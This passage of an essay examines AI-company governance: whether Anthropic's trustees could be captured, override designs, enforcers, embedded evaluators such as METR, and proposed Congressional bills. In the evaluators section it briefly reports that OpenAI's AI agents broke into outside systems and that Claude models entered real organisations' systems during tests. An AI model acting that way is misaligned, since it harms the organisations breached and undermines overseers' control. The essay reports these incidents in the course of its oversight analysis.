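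Several approvals on Calvin's list should count as little more than one if they have the same underlying reason. Amodei wrote that many of these decisions follow from a single strategy, which he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic tries to stay among the leading developers because it thinks a leader can do more to raise safety standards across the industry. A trustee who accepts that strategy would approve the computing deals and the research spending, and perhaps the policy change as well.

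### Whether the Trust is powerless

In his 2024 AI Lab Watch essay, Zach Stein-Perlman criticized Anthropic for not publishing how large a majority of stockholders could override the Trust. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have held enough stock to do it easily. Anthropic could have published the percentages with little trouble, so Stein-Perlman inferred that the details would look bad.

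Anthropic's lawyers had defended the override as a protection for stockholders, and part of the criticism no longer applies, because Amazon and Google now hold nonvoting shares and the Trust has elected several directors. But founders and employees now have an override of their own, and the trust agreement was still private in early October 2026. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of capture, because companies keep many harmless contracts private. It is stronger evidence when people have asked for one particular document for years and the company could publish a few numbers instead of the full text.

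Stein-Perlman objected to the secrecy and suggested that an auditor could read the agreement and publish an opinion on it. He did not accuse the trustees of disloyalty or claim that they should have as much power as possible.

If he was right about the Trust's weakness, the trustees' approvals are even less useful as evidence of capture. Loyal trustees who expected to be overruled might also approve 98% of proposals, in which case a hundred approvals in a row would leave the chance of capture at 20%. Critics therefore cannot fully rely on both arguments at once. If the trustees had no power to stop the policy change in February 2026, their failure to stop it is not evidence of disloyalty.

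## Designs that make capture harder, and what they cost

Many of the records that would show whether Anthropic's trustees are loyal probably already exist, so some remedies for capture would take little more than a decision to publish them. Others would need a new trust agreement or a new law. Most would make trustees harder for investors and founders to pressure, but also harder for anyone to correct.

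### Publishing the agreement and the record

Publishing the trust agreement would help outsiders tell a weak trust from a captured one, because they would know who can overrule the trustees, by what majority, and who can sue them. It would not change any trustee's incentives. The charter in force before the listing contains little of this information. loops found a clause for turning the Trust's share into ordinary stock, but using it requires the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock.

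Meta has published the agreement behind its Oversight Board, and California published its agreement with OpenAI, without obvious harm to either company. The main drawback of publishing such an agreement is that opponents of the trustees would learn exactly which votes they need.

A yearly list of recusals and refused information requests would do more, because it would expose conflicts of interest and managers who withhold information. If the Trust had published one, the public might know whether Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar recused himself from any decisions before he left to work for Anthropic.

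*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record for every important decision at an AI developer. Before acting, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still stop it. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that names the person responsible but not the people who objected, so that a junior employee could object safely.

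The most useful suggestion from Rosenbacke and colleagues for judging trustees is to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. Outsiders currently see only approvals, which loyal and captured trustees produce at similar rates. But Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against scoring trustees by the number of projects they stop. Trustees could raise that score by rejecting harmless plans, just as a surgeon can keep the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

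Publishing the trustees' reasons would make the trustees less candid. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in a 2008 article that its policymakers then became less willing to voice dissent in the meetings. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that publication made less experienced members conform more but also prepare better, and that the better preparation seemed to matter more.

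Trustees could publish recusals immediately and their reasons two years later, when the model they discussed would be out of date. They already have a place to do this in the closing commentary they write in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work".

### Who picks the trustees, and for how long

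If an outside body nominated trustees, the company would have less influence over who supervises it. The news agency Reuters, now part of Thomson Reuters, has a system like this. Its trustees hold a special share that lets them outvote other stockholders to protect the agency's independence, and representatives of the European Court of Human Rights and of press associations help vet new trustees.

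In 2007 those trustees let the Thomson family take control of Reuters, despite a rule against any owner holding 15% or more. Their chair, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive. He may have been right, but trustees at an AI developer will hear a similar argument whenever a rival gets ahead, and choosing them carefully does not guarantee that they will resist it.

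Outside nominators can have conflicts of interest. A scientific academy that hoped for money from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would have a reason to suggest agreeable people, and a government would have a reason to suggest its friends. Oversight Board members Yoshino and Lemos prefer overseers who control their own membership. As a compromise, an outside body could offer three names for each vacancy and let the trustees choose.

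Longer terms would help trustees who fear losing their seats. Since 1970, judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court have served a single, nonrenewable 12-year term. All five of Anthropic's trustee seats currently come up for renewal every year. If each trustee instead served one five-year term, with one term ending each year, it would take three years to replace a majority.

Appointing trustees for a single long term would end the frequent re-evaluation that Anthropic wanted. A lazy or captured trustee could stay for years unless a court removed her, and she would have more time to become friends with the managers. The change makes most sense if non-renewal is a bigger danger than friendship. Nothing public suggests that the Trust has ever refused to renew a dissenter, so the case for a single long term at Anthropic is fairly weak.

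### Money, advice and later jobs

Anthropic currently pays the Trust at a rate of about $11.2 million a year. An endowment of $280 million could provide that indefinitely if the trustees spent 4% of it each year. The endowment would equal about 0.3% of what investors paid for shares in the public offering.

With a secure budget, the trustees could hire engineers to read full test reports and lawyers independent of the company. The lawyers would matter most in a dispute over the override, when the trustees would need to know how much they could risk. The drawback is that an endowment would also fund trustees who had begun pursuing a private cause.

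A cheaper version could follow the federal rule that a listed company must pay for the lawyers and advisers its audit committee hires, in amounts the committee decides. Anthropic could promise to pay for the Trust's advisers on the same terms, perhaps with a ceiling. The OpenAI Foundation already has something close to this, because its board has the final say on what staff and services the company must provide.

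Bans on later jobs have a longer history. A senior examiner at a US bank regulator must wait a year after leaving before working for a bank she has examined. Federal Reserve governors may not work for a member bank for two years after leaving office, unless they completed a full 14-year term.

A two-year ban on former trustees taking jobs at Anthropic would have kept Cuéllar from joining the company until August 2028, and the remaining trustees could not hope for similar offers. Anthropic would have lost a well-qualified executive. Some good candidates might refuse to become trustees, since few people understand AI developers and most of them want to keep working in the field. California's rule against most noncompete agreements could also be an obstacle to such a ban.

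A ban on grants is harder to design. Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged so much stock to charity that almost any nonprofit could hope for some of it. If the ban covered every organization that employs a trustee, a malaria charity might lose tens of millions of dollars because its director had joined the Trust. More likely, she would decline the seat, and the Trust would lose candidates who have run large charities.

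A narrower rule could cover only new gifts from the company, its founders and its largest investors, while the trustee serves and for two years afterwards. The founders could agree to it in writing. A rule that also covered thousands of employees would be hard to enforce, partly because some of them give through accounts that hide their names, but a gift from one engineer is less likely to sway a trustee.

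### An enforcer with no stake in the company

These rules would do little good if only the company and its stockholders could enforce them. Jersey and Bermuda, which also allow purpose trusts, have stronger enforcement rules than Delaware. Jersey requires a noncharitable purpose trust to have an enforcer who is not one of its trustees. In Bermuda, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce such a trust if nobody else is able and willing to.

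Delaware already lets a trust agreement name an enforcer, so Anthropic and the trustees could probably add one without new legislation. For example, the agreement could name a retired judge chosen by the Court of Chancery, with a right to read the minutes and a budget for lawsuits. A trustee who took a large gift before a vote would then risk being sued by someone with no reason to protect her.

The alternative is to let the state sue. Delaware's attorney general has dealt with OpenAI since 2024 and would have subpoenas and experienced staff, but would also bring electoral politics into enforcement, as Pennsylvania's attorney general did in the Hershey case.

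A private enforcer would have different faults. Like the guardians Fried and Reiter criticize, she would answer to nobody. An ambitious one might sue over every release she disliked, leaving courts to review decisions that belong to the board. The agreement could limit her to claims of disloyalty, such as undisclosed gifts and votes traded for favors. She would then be good at catching misconduct that leaves records, as Denmark's foundation supervisors are, but could rarely act against trustees who simply defer to management.

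### The override as a choice between two failures

A supermajority override lets investors take away trustees' powers in a serious disagreement. It gives investors a way, which they would otherwise lack, to stop trustees from ruining a company for a private cause, but they could also use it against trustees who were right to delay a dangerous model.

Fried and Reiter call guardians "partly insulated" when investors can override them and "fully insulated" when investors cannot, as at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Both companies had a public crisis, and Fried and Reiter predict that few others will choose full insulation. The choices of Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati seem to support this prediction. Both researchers left OpenAI and founded companies without guardians, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

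Fried told Gioino that the override makes Anthropic's Trust workable because guardians who want to keep their positions will back off when investors strongly object. They can still push the company in a certain direction, Fried said, but "they can't go too far." A governance arrangement also has to work for decades, under successors who may be less agreeable than the people in office now.

Critics object to this effect. The Trust exists for rare cases in which safety is very expensive, and investors are most likely to use an override in those cases. Some have imagined an activist investor who buys enough stock to reach the threshold, removes the trustees, installs managers who care only about profit, and sells once the share price has risen.

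The founders' voting bloc changes this argument. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust together, so an activist would need their support to do so. Gioino's headline described the structure in June 2026, when a supermajority of investors could still override the Trust. Since the listing, the founders' veto has been the larger concern.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Public investors can do very little to stop a six-month delay that the trustees and founders both support, but founders who oppose the delay need only their staff's support to overrule the trustees. Investors have therefore lost much of the protection that Fried valued, without the trustees becoming any freer to confront the people who run the company.

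Some people will prefer this, because the founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity and may care more about the mission than a pension fund does. But the founders also have more personal control at stake.

The founders' veto may not be permanent. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, a transition begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The separate amendment conditions of the Trust's share will determine whether ordinary investors then regain a veto. Trustees appointed in the 2040s might therefore answer to a different group than today's trustees do.

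Other designs could make this choice less stark. An override could take effect only after a year's public notice, which would prevent a sudden purge but delay action against a trustee who was doing serious damage. Another design would count votes by the square root of each stockholder's shares. An owner of a million shares would get 1,000 votes, while 10,000 people with 100 shares each would get 100,000 between them. However, a large owner could get around this rule by dividing its shares among many companies.

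The most promising change may be to let stockholders use the override to remove trustees without abolishing the Trust. They could dismiss a trustee who used the company to campaign against nuclear power, but an outside body would nominate a successor with the same powers. This would address much of Fried and Reiter's concern, since stockholders could remove any trustee. It would also make the override less useful to investors who only want faster releases, because the next trustees might be just as strict.

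OpenAI may soon face the same choice. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made a stock market listing difficult. If investors asked for an override, the states could insist on this weaker kind.

### Evaluators as the trustees' eyes

All these remedies assume that trustees know what is happening inside the company, but sometimes even its managers do not. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized network traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. By then the company's AI agents had broken into outside systems. A Foundation director who asked in June whether anything was wrong might have been told, in good faith, that nothing was.

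After that incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. The company already had the evidence, but nobody had looked for it.

Outside evaluators with access to such files could help. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. thezvi notes that Anthropic will do this on its own, while the rest of Amodei's plan to slow AI development depends on the whole industry.

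In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had this access. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

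OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its agreements with METR, the safety lab Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Redactions make sense in a public report, which a hacker or a competitor might read, but much less sense in a report to the trustees, who can promise confidentiality. Both companies could let evaluators send full reports to Anthropic's trustees or the Foundation's safety committee at the same time as they send them to management, and give evaluators a right to meet the trustees or committee alone. This would cost almost nothing and would stop managers from choosing what the trustees see. It would also put evaluators, who can only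 warn, in direct contact with people who have some power to act.

Bank examiners' experience suggests that evaluators working inside an AI company could be captured too. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Beim found that examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed described seeing capture set in within three weeks. People who work in the same building as the staff they inspect come to depend on that staff's goodwill. Rotating evaluators every year or two would reduce this dependence, but new ones would need months to learn the company's systems.

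### The dispute over METR's donors

Evaluators can have conflicts of interest even if the company pays them nothing. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass accused METR of depending on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Protos did not check Bass's claims, but its article *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that his post drew nearly 5 million views and called for a congressional investigation.

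Protos, citing Forbes, reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, worth up to $12 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Bass argues that this wealth supports METR through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. METR recently announced $71 million in new commitments over six months.

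Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to the foundation and bring "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to his organization. Critics also pointed out that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Coefficient Giving.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy says that METR has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it aims for "broad and independent funders". Protos adds that METR refuses money from AI developers, though they give it a lot of free access to their models for testing. The policy answers the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but not Bass's charge that METR's donors gain when Anthropic's share price rises.

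Moskovitz's reply doesn't fully answer the concern either, because a donor who gains nothing personally may still want a foundation to have more money to give away. The important question is whether these donors would cut METR's funding after a report that hurt Anthropic, and Bass presented nothing to show that they would. They have long funded work on the dangers of AI, so they might welcome a harsh report.

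Outsiders will be able to partly test Bass's claim, because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The claim would become much more plausible if METR's reports were consistently gentler on Anthropic for similar problems. But METR has ties to OpenAI too. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. In a field this small, few evaluators will be free of such ties.

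METR could publish which of its large donors hold stock in the companies it assesses. A bigger change would be for every large developer to pay a fee into a common fund, which a public body would divide among evaluators. No donor could then threaten to withdraw its money, but the evaluators would depend on the government instead.

### What Congress has proposed

Fried and Reiter doubt that regulators can rely on companies to install strong guardians voluntarily. As of early December 2026, Congress was considering other kinds of oversight. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

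Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

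A government evaluator would not depend on a company's permission or a donor's money, and a regulator who could block a release would make the trustees' loyalty less critical. But the government buys AI systems and has reasons to want some of them quickly, so trustees would still be useful when officials pressed for a hurried release.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. None of the provisions Transformer describes concerns trustees. An evaluator who found that a company had hidden a failed safety test could report it, but investigating a large gift to a trustee's charity would probably be outside the evaluator's job unless lawmakers added it.
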